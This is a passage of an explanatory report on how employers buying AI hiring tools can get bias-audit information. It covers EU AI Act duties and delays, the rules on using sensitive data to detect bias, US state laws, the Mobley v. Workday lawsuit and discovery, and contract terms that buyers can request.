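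The vendor in the running example would therefore write the technical file, check its own model against the requirements and declare the model compliant. No outsider has to look at the training data before the first employer uses the product. A regulator can examine the file later, but only if it has the time and a reason.

By contrast, if a medical device already needs outside certification under medical law, the assessment body also checks it against the AI Act and can see the datasets. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of bodies that certify medical devices, says the association's members will need access to manufacturers' data and sometimes to independent datasets for extra tests. Independent data could reveal problems that the manufacturer's data might miss, such as those the chest X-ray study found on new populations.

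A buyer can get more information by becoming a provider itself, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system or adapting a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The original vendor must then give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing.

But the employer also takes on a provider's legal duties, which few would want. The original vendor can avoid having to help by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, and a chatbot company could do this in its standard terms.

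### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data protection law places special limits on sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, religion and health, but not age or sex. The original AI Act let vendors of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to vendors and deployers of other AI systems.

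The permission applies only where using the data is strictly necessary. The user must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. Zaccour and colleagues' results would help show this for synthetic data. The user must also secure the data, control and document who sees it, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lawmakers restored the "strictly necessary" test after the Commission had proposed a looser one.

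A further condition, that the organisation must not let "other parties" access the sensitive data, could make outside audits difficult. An employer could compare ethnic groups itself, but it may be unable to send those records to its vendor or to a university researcher. It is less clear whether a hired auditor who works under the employer's instructions counts as another party. One solution is for the employer to run the auditor's code itself, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports.

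The new article permits deployers to look for bias but doesn't require them to. It is already in force, so an employer can rely on it before the rest of the high-risk rules take effect. The Commission has proposed changes to the general data protection law, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers were still negotiating them after the AI amendments passed.

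### When the European rules begin

In December 2026, a buyer can't yet use most of the rights to information described above. The amendments moved the start of the high-risk requirements for hiring, credit and similar systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley attributes the change mainly to a delay in writing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

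If a vendor puts a hiring model on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the vendor significantly changes the design after that date. Cooley reads this as also allowing the vendor to keep selling copies of the same model. An employer that bought one in 2029 might therefore have no right to the instructions that come with a newer product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

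This exception may also discourage vendors from improving old models, because fixing a fairness problem might require a redesign that could bring the model under the Act.

### What American states require

New York City makes employers responsible for a bias audit but does not require vendors to supply the records. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as enacted in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers a summary of the training data, the known risks of discrimination and how they had tested for it. Developers could still withhold trade secrets. The law would have entitled an employer to get this information directly from its vendor, but lawmakers later postponed the start date to the end of June 2026 and debated replacing the law, so an employer would need to check the current statute before relying on the original terms.

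Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The ban doesn't require vendors to share anything, so an employer could be liable for a disparity whose cause it has no right to investigate. This gives employers a strong reason to ask for information before they buy.

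### The lawsuit against Workday

A vendor may also have to reveal information in court. Workday sells employers software for handling job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California that began in 2023, Derek Mobley and other job seekers allege that this software discriminates against applicants. They argue that Workday can be liable as the employers' agent because its tools help decide which applicants advance.

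The court has refused to dismiss the case, according to Midpage's summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), but it hasn't decided whether Workday discriminated. Then, in May 2025, the judge let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a "low bar". In June 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

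The central dispute is whether Workday's customers all use essentially the same system. The order from the Northern District of California records Mobley's allegation that the tools reflect employers' biases and learn from biased data. Workday replied that the effects could differ between employers, for example if a tool trained itself on each employer's own workforce. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this as a reason to stop the applicants from suing together, and treated the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people as a single policy.

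Workday also argued that it doesn't reject anyone. The judge answered that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. This matters for other vendors because many also provide scores and leave the final decision to the customer.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective action over age, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says the case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data. It says each customer switches these features on and configures them for itself. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the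 decisions they challenge".

If these facts are right, an audit of one feature at one employer would reveal little about another feature, or about the same feature with different settings. Workday's argument against a group lawsuit would therefore also give buyers a reason not to rely on a single audit of the whole product.

Another of Workday's arguments is less convincing as evidence of fairness, because it relies on reports from people who joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them. Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Suppose employers without the features reject 80 per cent of older applicants, and employers with them reject 90 per cent. The features would have halved an older applicant's chance of success, but rejected applicants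 would describe the same experience at both kinds of employer. To find the difference, an auditor would need the rejection rates for all applicants, including the successful ones.

The comparison does help Workday on the narrower question of whether its software affected each plaintiff, which a plaintiff has to show. Many of these rejections came from employers that weren't using the disputed features, and Workday says there is no evidence that it scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined.

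### What a lawsuit can bring to light

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. An employer or researcher with no legal claim can't do this. The filings in the Workday case have already made public details that a rejection email would be unlikely to reveal: which features are in dispute, that two companies built them, and that customers can turn them off.

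Discovery can't produce records that nobody kept. According to Workday, the data from discovery doesn't include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, even though the collective's claim is based on it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. An analyst could estimate age from graduation dates, which résumés often include, but older applicants may be especially likely to leave them out.

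Litigation is also too slow to check a model before it is used. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027, about four years after the case began. By then vendors may have retrained or replaced the models. The two sides can also agree to keep sensitive documents confidential, so a buyer may never see the most informative ones.

The prospect of liability could have more effect than the documents. A vendor that might have to pay damages has a reason to test its model for unfairness before selling it, but also a reason not to write down bad results, since a future plaintiff could demand them.

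### Why vendors withhold information, and possible compromises

Vendors have three main reasons for refusing access. A competitor could use the model's parameters, features or training methods to copy the product. The training data may contain personal details about people who applied to the vendor's other customers and never agreed to let an auditor read them. Access also creates a security risk, because someone who knew exactly how the model scored résumés could write one to exploit it, and each extra copy of the parameters could be stolen.

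These reasons best justify refusing to publish the parameters or the raw training data. They are much weaker grounds for refusing to give a customer a table of how many people the model selected from each group. Such a table reveals almost nothing about how the model works, and it needn't identify anyone if the groups are large. A vendor may fear the legal risk of showing an impact ratio below 0.8, but that risk doesn't make the table a trade secret.

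Supervised access addresses many of the remaining concerns. The AI Act allows assessment bodies and regulators to examine data remotely through a controlled connection, with security safeguards. A vendor could offer a hired auditor similar access, much as Casper and colleagues suggest. The auditor could then check whether Group B's records were scarce or poorly labelled without taking them away. The main weakness is that the vendor controls the connection, so the auditor must trust that it leads to the real data.

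A buyer without a legal right to information can ask for one in its contract. The terms below start with those that would burden the vendor least.

| Contract term | Problem it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Selection counts for each group, separately for each type of job | Pooled averages can hide disparities |
| A saved score and version number for every application, and notice of updates | An old audit may describe a different model |
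| Permission to share scores and test results with an auditor | Confidentiality clauses can block an audit |
| A list of features and an accurate description of the target and training data, with compensation if it is false | The buyer can't verify the vendor's statements |
| Supervised access to the training data if the employer finds a disparity it can't explain | Results alone rarely reveal the cause |

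The last term is the hardest to get, and a small employer may lack the bargaining power to get any of them. Large customers can make these terms a condition of buying, and several small ones could negotiate together. The best time to ask is before signing, because a vendor has less reason to agree once the employer depends on its product.
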